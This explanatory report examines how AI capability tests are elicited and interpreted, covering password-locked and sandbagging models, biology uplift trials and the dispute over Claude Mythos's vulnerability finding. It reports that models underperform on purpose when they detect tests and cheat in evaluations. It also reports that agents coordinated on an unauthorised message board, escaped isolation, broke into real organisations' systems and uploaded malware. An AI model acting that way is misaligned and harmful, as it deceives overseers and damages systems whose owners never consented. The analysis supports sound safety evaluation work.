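| Adding random noise to the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
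| Retraining selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

On the password-locked models, the two prompting tricks beat both ordinary kinds of fine-tuning, most likely because the fine-tuning used too little data. In their main experiments, Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on only four demonstrations, while Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. But no technique was best on every model. A tester who relied on worked examples would have got 27% from the circuit-broken base model, while one who wrote the first few words of the model's answer would have got 61%.

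The last row is the study's own method. Attention heads are components that pass information between different parts of a text. The researchers compared the heads' activity when a model was answering honestly and when it was holding back, then retrained only the heads whose links to related heads had weakened most. Without the password, they could not observe the model answering honestly, so they approximated that state by writing the start of the answer for it. The method might therefore do worse on a model that does not respond to having its answer started this way.

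Results varied just as much when the researchers instructed ordinary models to underperform. On multiple-choice exam questions, fine-tuning raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from about 17% to 74%, while worked examples raised it only to 20%. Qwen3-32B reached 73% with worked examples and averaged 64% with full fine-tuning, which gave widely different results between runs. Writing the start of one model's answers for it lowered its score on a test of hazardous knowledge by 15.5 points.

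The ranking also depends on which techniques the lock's designers guarded against. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their multiple-choice models to answer badly even after seeing a correct worked example in the prompt, so prompting with examples was likely to fail on them. A tester therefore has good reason to try several techniques and keep the highest score.

### A lock that resists reinforcement learning

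Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model tries, so it cannot teach a model to succeed at a task if the model never tries an approach that works. Jang and colleagues tried to build such models by training Qwen3-14B to follow particular strategies for underperforming.

One model held back on coding tasks whenever the code loaded Inspect, the AI Security Institute's evaluation software. It passed about 65% of the tests without this trigger and about 20% with it. A lightly trained version doubled or tripled its score under reinforcement learning, but a more thoroughly trained one hardly improved.

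The effect of reinforcement learning also depended on the model's strategy. On multiple-choice biology questions, accuracy rose from 25% to over 50% for a model that aimed for any wrong answer. A model that usually picked the shortest answer did not improve, probably because it varied its answers too little for the training to find something better.

Fine-tuning on good demonstrations restored performance in the locked models that researchers tried it on. A biology model that underperformed when its prompt contained an evaluation tag recovered within 10 training steps, and the more resistant coding model recovered within about 100. The researchers took the coding demonstrations from a smaller model and filtered them for quality. Jang and colleagues treat this as a sanity check more than a solution, since testers may have no such demonstrations for the abilities that worry them most. Their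 models also reasoned explicitly about underperforming, which made it easier to detect.

### Does a planted ability resemble a natural one?

Collins's objection to calibration applies here. A trained-in lock stands in for whatever might hide an ability in an ordinary model, and the two may differ. Greenblatt and colleagues list several possible differences. Their locks depend on a simple condition, while natural ones might depend on the context in complicated ways. They also trained some of the models to do the task well just before hiding the ability, which may have left it unusually easy to elicit. And an ordinary model might never show the ability during training, so reinforcement learning would have nothing to reinforce.

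They tested part of this worry on a toy task by training very small models that had the password lock from the beginning. Unlocking these models still worked, but it took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had learned the task first. This is somewhat reassuring, though a toy model with a password is very different from a large model that hides an ability for its own reasons.

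A more practical limitation is that many real tests miss abilities for reasons unrelated to locks. Meta's 2024 security test missed an ability mainly because the models had no debugger and no chance to reason. Greenblatt and colleagues say their method checks only for abilities that someone could reach with a prompt, and does not measure what tools would add. So a team could recover every planted ability and still give the hospital model a bad scaffold.

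The best control for that kind of error may be a real case in which a test is known to have underestimated a model. Someone could give the team the old model and the test, without revealing the later score, and see how close the team gets to it. But it is hard to find enough of these cases. Greenblatt and colleagues turned to planted abilities partly because they knew of only a few natural failures.

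### Are the testers better than the attackers?

A developer can also argue for its elicitation without any control. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) sets a demanding standard: testers should get close to the most the model can do, or know how to extrapolate to it from what they observed. It describes the science of doing this as nascent. A comparison with attackers asks for less, because the testers only have to get as much out of the model as the attackers would. The argument needs four premises:

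1. The testers have at least as much skill, time and money as the attackers.
2. They have at least as much access to the model and to useful tools and data.
3. Elicitation methods do not improve between the test and the attack.
4. The model performs as well for the testers as it would for the attackers.

This argument is attractive because it isn't circular. An outsider can check the testers' experience, hours and budget without knowing whether the model has the ability. The attackers' resources have to be guessed, but the guess need not be very precise for a gang that can use the model only through a chat window.

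Large numbers of attackers can undermine the claim about skill and time. If 1,000 amateurs search independently and each has a 0.1% chance of finding a prompt that works, there is a 63% chance that at least one will find it. A test team with a 50% chance is therefore less likely to succeed than the amateurs as a group, even though it is far better than any one of them. If the amateur who succeeds posts the prompt online, everyone has it. The fair comparison is therefore with the whole pool of attackers, as Redwood Research does when it compares 100 contractors with all the likely lone terrorists.

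Elicitation methods improve, so the argument that elicitation was adequate has to be renewed. Redwood answers that testers can read the same published research as attackers and use it when they repeat the evaluation, though this helps only while the developer can still withdraw the model.

The premise about the model's own performance is the easiest to overlook. Redwood distinguishes between what a human attacker could get out of a model and whether ordinary use might unlock something that the test did not. If a model holds back when it detects a test, an unskilled user might get help in ordinary use that expert testers could not. Hiring better testers would not necessarily fix this, so developers who worry about it need a different argument.

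### Can fine-tuning remove underperformance?

Redwood sets out such an argument, based on fine-tuning the model for the dangerous task. Sandbagging is its main example, but the reasoning also covers less sinister causes, such as a model's habit of imitating an average human. It has three premises:

1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it would also underperform on the training tasks.
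2. The training penalises underperformance.
3. Training removes the underperformance that it penalises.

If there are too few training tasks, a model might underperform only on tasks that the training doesn't cover. Redwood imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who randomly puts five in the training set and five in the test set. Suppose the model holds back only on the task of colluding with other AI systems. That task has a 50% chance of ending up in the test set, and the model could then fail it even after training had brought out its abilities on the other tasks. Adding more tasks of the same kind would help, but they are expensive to make.

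A model might also behave differently in training because it can distinguish its own writing from someone else's. It could copy an expert's demonstration faithfully and still underperform when it writes the whole answer itself. One remedy is to mix human and model text irregularly within each demonstration, so the model cannot predict whose words come next.

The training penalises underperformance only if the demonstrations or the grading are good enough, and for some tasks no human can demonstrate the best strategy. On METR's research engineering tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts, so training them to copy the experts might make them worse. Rewards don't solve the problem if graders cannot recognise an excellent answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ways to get truthful answers on tasks beyond human supervision, and found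 that none worked reliably across three realistic challenges. Getting truthful answers is a different goal from drawing out a dangerous ability, but both lack a reliable human standard.

The claim that training removes what it penalises has the most evidence. Redwood reasons that holding back is a simple habit, so a few examples should remove it, just as they can remove refusals. Greenblatt and colleagues' results fit that prediction. Jang and colleagues found an exception with reinforcement learning, when the model avoids the behaviour that would earn a reward. Redwood also raises the possibility, hard to test at present, that over weeks of work a future model might pick up abilities that its training did not directly produce and that further training could not bring out.

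Together, the premises are fairly safe for an ability that skilled people already have. For example, a hacker can write out several attacks on simulated networks, and testers can train the model on some and test it on others. The premises are much weaker for a kind of attack that nobody has invented.

### Finding 18 planted abilities out of 20

Suppose the team behind the hospital test receives 20 other models, each with a planted hacking ability. It runs its usual procedure without the passwords and finds the ability in 18. This looks like a good result, though the two misses matter too. How much should it change the mind of a sceptic who puts *e* at 0.3?

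That depends on how firmly the sceptic holds the figure. Suppose they hold it as if they had seen elicitation work in 3 out of 10 earlier cases. If they accept the planted abilities as a fair sample, they now have 21 successes out of 30, so *e* rises to 0.7. Under the formula for null results, the likelihood ratio for a hundred failures on the hospital network then falls from 0.70 to about 0.30. Someone who was 50% sure before those failures that the model could break in should now be 23% sure after them, rather than 41%. If the sceptic held the figure as if they had seen 30 successes in 100 cases, *e* would rise only to 0.4, and the same person should be about 38% sure.

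Twenty planted abilities are also a small sample. Finding 18 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 68% to 99%, and the range is wider if all 20 models share one base model and one type of lock. The cautious developer in Kaur's example needed *e* to be above 99%. To support that figure with planted abilities alone, the team would have to plant about 300 and find every one.

Suppose a sceptic also thinks there is a 50% chance that the planted abilities were as hard to find as natural ones. The team's score is evidence about whether they were, so the sceptic should not simply raise *e* from 0.3 to 0.5, halfway to 0.7. If the planted abilities were as hard to find as natural ones, this sceptic would have expected the team to find about 6, and the chance of exactly 18 was only about 1 in 1,900. If they were not, and the sceptic had no idea what score to expect, every score from 0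 to 20 was equally likely and the chance of 18 was 1 in 21.

The high score therefore makes the sceptic almost certain that the planted abilities were a poor substitute. Their probability that the substitute was good falls from 50% to about 1%, *e* stays at roughly 0.30, and the probability that the model can break into the network stays at 41%. This is a numerical example of Collins's regress. The sceptic has made no mistake in reasoning, and an even higher score would not have persuaded them any more.

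The team is more likely to convince a sceptic if they agree beforehand on how difficult the control should be. The team could ask the sceptic to design the locks, or to choose real cases in which earlier tests missed an ability, and then to predict how many abilities the team will find. If the sceptic chose cases as hard as the failures they fear and predicted 6, they cannot so easily explain away a result of 18. They can still say they misjudged the difficulty, but then they have to doubt their own choice of cases as well as the team's elicitation.

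## How much a positive result can show

If the model fetches the file from the fifth machine, the testers tried hard enough. People then ask whether they helped too much, and whether breaking into a simulated network is good evidence that the model could break into a hospital's.

### Three claims that a success may support

When a model fetches the file in 6 of 20 runs, people may take this as evidence for three different claims:

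1. The model broke into this network, with this scaffold and these instructions.
2. It could have broken in without the testers' help.
3. Its ability makes serious harm more likely, for example because a gang could now lock a hospital's records and previously could not.

A success that other people can reproduce settles what the model did, but not what it could do unaided or whether anyone is in more danger. Barnett and Thiergart write that completing a task "conclusively establishes" the ability to do it, as a lower bound. That holds if the model worked out the attack instead of reciting a solution from its training data. They add that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one context carries over to another. A tester who tries the model on a random sample from a collection of simulated networks can estimate its success rate on the rest of the collection, but can't use that sample to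 estimate its success rate on a real hospital's network, which is outside the collection.

This test therefore gives a developer far too little evidence to announce that the model can attack hospitals. A sceptic may be right that the test was artificial, but that does not show that the model failed to break in.

### Objections and how to check them

Sceptics of a positive result mostly raise six objections. Testers can check all of them, though at very different costs.

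| Objection | Check |
|---|---|
| A tester narrowed the search, for instance by naming the login page | Remove the hint, or point the model at every page in turn and count all the runs |
| The model saw the answer in training | Build a new network, or change the flaws, after the training data ends |
| Nobody was defending the network | Add working alarms and staff who respond to them |
| The simulation was too easy | Have human hackers of known skill attempt it |
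| The gang could have managed without the model | Give the task to similar people who have only the internet |
| Existing tools do the job just as well | Let those people use current hacking software and older models |

Removing a hint or changing a flaw takes little extra work and can be decisive. Pointing the model at every page, including the safe ones, also shows whether it reports a flaw wherever someone tells it to look. This check matters most when the model's only output is a written description of a supposed weakness.

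Answers can also leak from the test itself. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that models have started to cheat more in evaluations. A model might, for example, find the file's contents in a log that the testers forgot to delete. Testers should be able to catch this by reading the transcripts of the successful runs.

Comparisons with people cost more because evaluators have to recruit participants, but they bear most directly on the claim about harm. Comparing people who use the model with people who have only the internet shows what the model adds to a world without AI. But a gang can already download older models for free, so a developer deciding whether to release a new model also needs to know what it adds beyond the older ones.

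### How often would the success have happened anyway?

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the model can break into the network unaided, and that if it can, it has an 80% chance of succeeding in the test. How much a success should raise the 10% depends on how likely the model would be to succeed without that ability, because of hints, leaked answers or an easy setup.

If that would happen 2% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.02 = 40, and the probability rises to about 82%. If it would happen 40% of the time, the ratio is only 2, and the probability rises to about 18%. Two people could agree on everything else, including that the model fetched the file, and still reach these different probabilities because they disagree about whether the rate is 2% or 40%.

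Repeating the test doesn't resolve the dispute, because a leaked solution that produced the first success will produce later ones too. A changed test is much more useful, and a sceptic and a developer should both want to see its result. Suppose the person who puts the probability that the model is capable at 18% thinks the solution leaked, and the testers build a new network on which a leaked solution would lead to success only 2% of the time. If a capable model again has a 0.8 chance of succeeding, a success would raise the 18% to about 90%, while a failure would lower it to about 4%.

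Even at 90%, the claim about harm needs separate support. If such a model has only a 50% chance of giving gangs something they lack, the probability that it makes hospital attacks more likely is about 45%.

### Biology tests that work in one direction

In 2024 the researcher Luca Righetti pointed out that people seem to trust tests for biological danger only when a model fails them. If it fails, they conclude that it is probably safe, but if it passes, they decide that the test was too easy and ask for a harder one.

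The tests began with knowledge questions. When models did as well as top biology students, critics replied that anyone could look up the answers. Experts then wrote questions that a web search would not answer, and models matched PhD students who had an hour per question and full internet access. Critics replied that laboratory work takes more than recalling facts.

Testers moved on to troubleshooting, which means working out why an experiment went wrong. In 2024 models did much worse than PhD-level researchers on one such test, which looked reassuring, although the researchers could use tools that the models lacked. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, as Righetti later wrote for METR (2026). Critics could still object that a beginner would not know what to ask, or would lack the manual skill to follow the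 advice. Only a trial in a wet lab, where people handle real biological materials, could test that objection.

Righetti feared that models would soon pass every existing test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly precautions. Part of this has come true. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, and that models' recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks, which in theory matter more for real-world risk.

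Asking for a harder test after every success can be sound reasoning, even if it looks like unfairly changing the standard. Nearly every dangerous model would pass an easy quiz, and so would many harmless ones. The table uses invented pass rates and assumes a 10% prior probability that the model is dangerous.

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Probability of danger after a pass | After a failure |
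|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 99% | 60% | 15% | 0.3% |
| Hard laboratory trial | 50% | 1% | 85% | 5% |

If a model fails the quiz, that is strong evidence that it is safe, but a pass is only weak evidence that it is dangerous. The reverse is true of a hard trial, so if a developer replaces the quiz with the trial, a pass becomes persuasive evidence of danger but a failure is no longer persuasive evidence of safety.

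Righetti wanted a test whose success would justify expensive action, and proposed a randomised trial as a gold standard. Beginners would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Each would have $50,000, perhaps three months, and a secure laboratory equipped like a garage lab. They would have to find a method, buy the equipment and learn the skills themselves, and anyone who succeeded would receive a large payment.

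Righetti expected people to disagree even about this design, including over who counts as a beginner and whether a 5% success rate should cause alarm. The trial could also show a serious danger but little uplift, if most of the internet group succeeded too. Safeguards on AI models would then do little to reduce the danger.

### What the uplift trials found

Researchers have since run several smaller or easier versions of this experiment. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with employees who had never worked in a wet lab (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025). Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). The closest to the gold standard is a trial that Righetti helped to run (Hong, Kleinman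 and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

| | Los Alamos pilot | On-screen study | Eight-week laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 57 | 153 |
| Task | One common procedure, about three days | Written and coding problems, up to 13 hours each | Three core laboratory tasks |
| Models | ChatGPT o1 | Several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | Mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI |
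| Success with AI | 3 of 5 on the first attempt | About 17% of answers | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Success with the internet only | 1 of 5 on the first attempt | About 5% of answers | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Estimated effect (95% confidence interval) | Too few people to estimate | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high (2.63 to 6.87) | Success rate 0.79 times as high (0.24 to 2.62) |

The Los Alamos result could easily be luck. If the model made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the AI group would still occur about a quarter of the time. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, so the hint objection applies to both groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a pilot and argue that such work should focus more on how models help people and less on statistical significance.

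The on-screen study found a large effect, with accuracy rising a little over threefold (the 4.16 is an odds ratio). Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had much longer. On one long virology task, novices with models did no better than those without (0.53 against 0.58). Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave everyone the key research paper, which suggests that models helped on other tasks partly by finding the right information.

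The eight-week trial had the most careful design. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance and assigned participants to groups at random, and the scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Participants worked alone through 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The AI group received models without safety classifiers, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the result.

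The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, completing all three core tasks, but better on most of the smaller measures. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, the share of participants who reached the step was also higher in the AI group. After the trial, they pooled the data and estimated that AI access makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

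These three studies are hard to compare because they differ in tasks, models and participants. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) discusses the methodological problems of such experiments. Still, the effect was large in on-screen tasks and unclear in the laboratory, which gives some support to critics who had doubted that good answers would lead to good laboratory work.

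### Did the trials settle anything?

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters, including biosecurity experts and virologists, to predict the results of the eight-week trial. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Only 5.2% of the AI group did. Chance cannot plausibly explain this shortfall, because the 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate ends at about 13%.

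The trial provides much less evidence about the relative advantage of having a model. The forecasters expected AI access to more than double the success rate, and the trial does not rule out a doubling, since its interval extends to 2.62. So few people finished that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result", according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

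Assume a 5% chance of a false alarm if the models made no difference. Given those figures, someone who thought a doubling of the odds and no effect were equally likely should respond to the lack of a significant difference by lowering the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. For a tripling, the probability should fall from 50% to about 22%. So the trial is decent evidence against a very large effect and weak evidence against a moderate one.

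One complaint is that the participants used the models badly. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In the on-screen study, models working alone often beat novices who had help from models, scoring 0.49 against 0.25 on one molecular biology test. But in the eight-week trial, participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

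Whether it is a flaw in the trial that participants used the models badly depends on which users the developer is worried about. A group of beginners with eight weeks would probably use the models badly too. A group with a year might learn to use them well, or find someone who could, and the trial provides little evidence about that group. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

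Another complaint is that the models were out of date. Four new frontier models appeared during the trial, according to METR, and the results came out about six months after it ended. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, strengthens this complaint. They and their colleagues went back to the transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the task in which the AI group did worst relative to the internet group.

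In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 succeeded, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had also requested and used wrong materials. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. Wrong advice caused some of the failures, and the 2026 models they tested no longer made several of those mistakes.

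The 41% may be too optimistic for the whole group, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. Still, the reanalysis weakens the argument that models cannot help much because laboratory skill is hard to put into words. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and others, also disputes that argument, on the grounds that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on inexperience as a protection.

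The trial did settle a years-long dispute about how well beginners do without AI. Righetti expects this baseline to make later results easier to interpret. If a future trial finds that AI adds 15 percentage points, readers will know the starting figure. Righetti suggests running such trials about every six months and using quicker tests for models released in between. That only works if a developer can still tighten its safeguards after a worrying result. The eight-week trial cost $1.9 million, so Righetti regards finding skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money.

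Even a clear positive result would leave room for argument about harm. The trial gave participants the laboratory and the materials and split the work into separate tasks, while a real attacker would have to obtain everything and combine the steps. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. The median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The estimate only roughly doubled despite the fivefold advantage in the laboratory, presumably because the forecasters saw many other obstacles between making a virus and causing an outbreak.

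### Break-ins that nobody planned

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' systems during tests, producing evidence that no responsible tester would deliberately collect.

The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated it over several days on an unauthorised message board. About 700 agents took part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but together they did things that none could have done alone.

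Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the models connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise. One uploaded malware that ran on 15 systems, according to *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026).

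The first search had missed some transcripts, and Anthropic later found a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The UK institute AISI has also reported that, during its own tests, Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target depends on.

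Several of the usual objections don't apply to these cases. Nobody had planted the flaws in the victims' systems or built the systems to be easy, and a published solution to a practice exercise would have been little help against them. The organisations also had their normal defences in place. In two of Anthropic's first three cases, the victims didn't know about the break-in until Anthropic told them. Someone who dismissed earlier successes because models had beaten only artificial targets should now raise their estimate of what models can do to real ones.

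The objection about existing tools still applies to Anthropic's first three cases. The models got in through common weaknesses, such as weak passwords and services that required no login, which a moderately skilled person with free software can also exploit. Nobody measured how well a human would have done in the same time. Break-ins of this kind also show little about attacks on well-defended networks. That is only partly reassuring, because a ransom gang can choose its victims, and some hospitals presumably have weak passwords too.

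This objection is harder to make against OpenAI's case because, as Horne notes, its models escaped their isolation through a previously unknown flaw. A sceptic can point instead to the resources involved. A gang with a chat window does not have 700 agents or anything like a leading developer's computing budget, though a government might.

The models in Anthropic's tests also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards used in the public versions, as is normal for such tests, so the break-ins are little evidence of what an ordinary customer could do. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen sensitive data in the first three cases, so a sceptic can accept that the models got in but doubt that they could have carried out a damaging attack from start to finish.

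The cases also do not give a success rate. There were three break-ins in 141,000 transcripts, but nobody had asked the models to attack real organisations, and in most runs they presumably never tried. The figures therefore do not show that a model succeeds once in 47,000 attempts.

Testers cannot responsibly fill these gaps by repeating the accident. Anthropic suspended every cybersecurity test that might reach the public internet. Yet the open internet still appeals to testers who need realistic targets. Chris Canal of EquiStamp told Axios that when he explained to one leading AI company how much unpublished software flaws would cost, the company replied that its model could look for new ones online. That would answer the objection that testers plant the flaws, but it would risk breaking into more systems whose owners never agreed to be part of a test.

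## A worked case: the dispute over Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, and withheld it from the public because of its skill at attacking software. It gave selected companies access for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. Within two weeks, one security company had reported that small, cheap models could find the flaws Mythos had found, and another had replied that this test made the job too easy. Each side attributed the success cited by the other to the test conditions.

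The dispute concerns two skills that people often treated as one. Discovery means finding a flaw in software, and exploitation means turning a flaw into a working attack. An attacker needs both, while a defender who wants to fix a program mostly needs discovery.

### What Anthropic claimed

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to.

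They used a simple scaffold to find flaws. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, asked the model to find a security flaw, and let it run the program and use a debugger. They gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with the files it had ranked most likely to contain interesting flaws. A final copy filtered out trivial reports. On OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, about a thousand runs cost under $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw that would let an outsider crash a machine, along with several dozen other findings.

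The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. People often called the flaw a "$20,000 bug". *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that the $20,000 paid for the whole campaign. If "several dozen" findings means 24 to 48, each reported finding cost roughly $417 to $833, excluding the cost of checking the reports, which Anthropic did not publish.

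Searching for unknown flaws ruled out leaked answers but made the claims hard to verify. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic kept the details secret. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which outsiders could later use to confirm that the reports had existed in April. Contractors reviewed 198 reports and gave 89% of them the same severity rating as the model. Anthropic sends its most severe findings for such review, so the 198 were not a random sample of the thousands of findings it said it had.

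The clearest evidence on exploitation came from a repeated experiment. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment.

They also wrote that every exploit they discussed worked on a system with all defences on. This claim means less than it seems to for their main example, an attack on the operating system FreeBSD, because several of the usual defences did not cover the part of the code it attacked. They also reported that after several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model had no working attack from outside the machine, though it did build attacks for someone who already had an ordinary account. In some of the browser cases, staff worked with the model to make its first exploit more serious, so a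 sceptic can reasonably ask how much of the final attack the model would have produced alone.

### What cheaper models found

AISLE sells an AI system that finds and fixes software flaws. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by its founder, Stanislav Fort, described a test of eight models, most of them small and free to download. AISLE gave each model the single FreeBSD function that contained the flaw, explained what the function did and which part of its input came from the network, and asked for a security assessment. The models had no tools and gave one answer each. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, one of the eight answers gave the full explanation, and another described the code as robust.

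According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, sceptics widely cited these results as evidence that Anthropic had greatly exaggerated Mythos's abilities. Fort's claim was narrower. He wrote that Mythos was almost certainly very capable, that his tests gave an upper bound on what the small models would do in a fully autonomous scan, and that Mythos seemed to stand apart in building exploits. He had asked the small models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw and thought some of their answers were plausible, but nobody tested them.

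Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports a test closer to Anthropic's method. Vidoc ran GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in an open-source coding agent. The model first divided a file into chunks, then a separate agent examined each chunk and could also read the rest of the code. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in a cryptography library in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, while GPT-5.4 never did. Neither model fully reproduced either of two other findings.

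Scanning one file cost less than $30, but Vidoc chose files it knew contained a flaw. FreeBSD's kernel has about 35,000 files, so scanning them all at $30 each would cost about $1 million. Vidoc could reduce that cost by ranking the files first, as Anthropic did, but the ranking might miss the file with the flaw. Vidoc also did not publish how many false alarms came from the other chunks, and did not attempt Anthropic's exploit.

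Daniel Stenberg, the most quoted sceptic, had no rival product. He leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. Someone with access to Mythos scanned curl's code and sent the maintainers a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the maintainers accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false positives and the other an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false positives. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", because he saw no sign that it found flaws to a notably higher degree than earlier tools.

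Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI scanners had prompted two to three hundred fixes in curl. This made the test harder for Mythos, because the easier flaws were already gone. A fair comparison would have tested every tool on the same version of curl, from before those fixes.

But curl still had a number of vulnerabilities left to find. By late May, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary*, the project had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication in its next release. The Mythos scan had missed most of them, unless those were in newly written code. This may be a weakness of the model, or it may only be that one scan by one person finds less than many researchers with many tools.

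Almost everyone else in the dispute had a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic benefits if customers believe it has the strongest model, and AISLE benefits if they believe the software around the model matters more. Vidoc's article ends by recommending Vidoc's product. The conclusions closely match these interests, so the design of each test deserves more weight than its headline claim.

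### Isolating the code

A model that is given the vulnerable function doesn't have to search for it, and that search may be the hardest part of discovery. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the remaining task to telling a needle from a single straw.

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, measured how much the search matters by giving five public models either the whole file or only the flawed function. It ran each test eight times, without AISLE's hints. On the FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 named the right function as its main finding in two of eight runs, and no other model did so in any run. With the function alone, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the flaw in every run, though not always the full mechanism.

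Semgrep's failures might reflect inadequate elicitation. Semgrep made only eight runs, compared with Anthropic's thousand on OpenBSD, although Anthropic spread its runs over many files. The results for the OpenBSD flaw show that the setup also matters.

| Test | What the model received | Result on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Fort | The function, with context | Full explanation from 1 of 8 models |
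| Semgrep | The function, without hints | Opus 4.6: full explanation in 1 of 8 runs, most of it in the other 7 |
| Semgrep | The whole file | Opus 4.6: missed in 8 of 8 runs |
| Vidoc | The whole file, which the model split into chunks for separate agents | Opus 4.6: found in 3 of 3 runs |

Opus 4.6 failed in all eight runs in one set of tests and succeeded in all three in another on the same file, apparently because the scaffold was different. The companies also graded answers differently, which may explain some of the gap, but Semgrep's whole-file runs did not even name the right function.

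The two camps therefore made the same kind of objection. Fort argued that much of Mythos's success came from the system around it, which ranks files, runs many copies and filters the results. Semgrep argued that the small models' success came from the people who had isolated the code. Both can be right, because a scaffold that divides a program into pieces does automatically what AISLE had done by hand. Discovery depends on how much effort it takes to narrow the search when nobody knows where the flaw is.

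### The price of false alarms

A cheap model that is poor at choosing where to look can compensate by examining everything. This works only if someone can tell its real findings from its mistakes, and AISLE's first test gave reason for doubt. After a reader complained, Fort ran six of the models three times each on both the flawed FreeBSD function and the officially fixed version. They flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs, but also flagged the fixed version in 12 of 18.

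An alarm was therefore only 1.5 times as likely on flawed code as on fixed code. If one piece of code in 1,000 contained such a flaw, an alarm would raise the probability of a flaw from 0.1% to 0.15%. The models may do better on ordinary code, since a fixed function still looks much like a flawed one.

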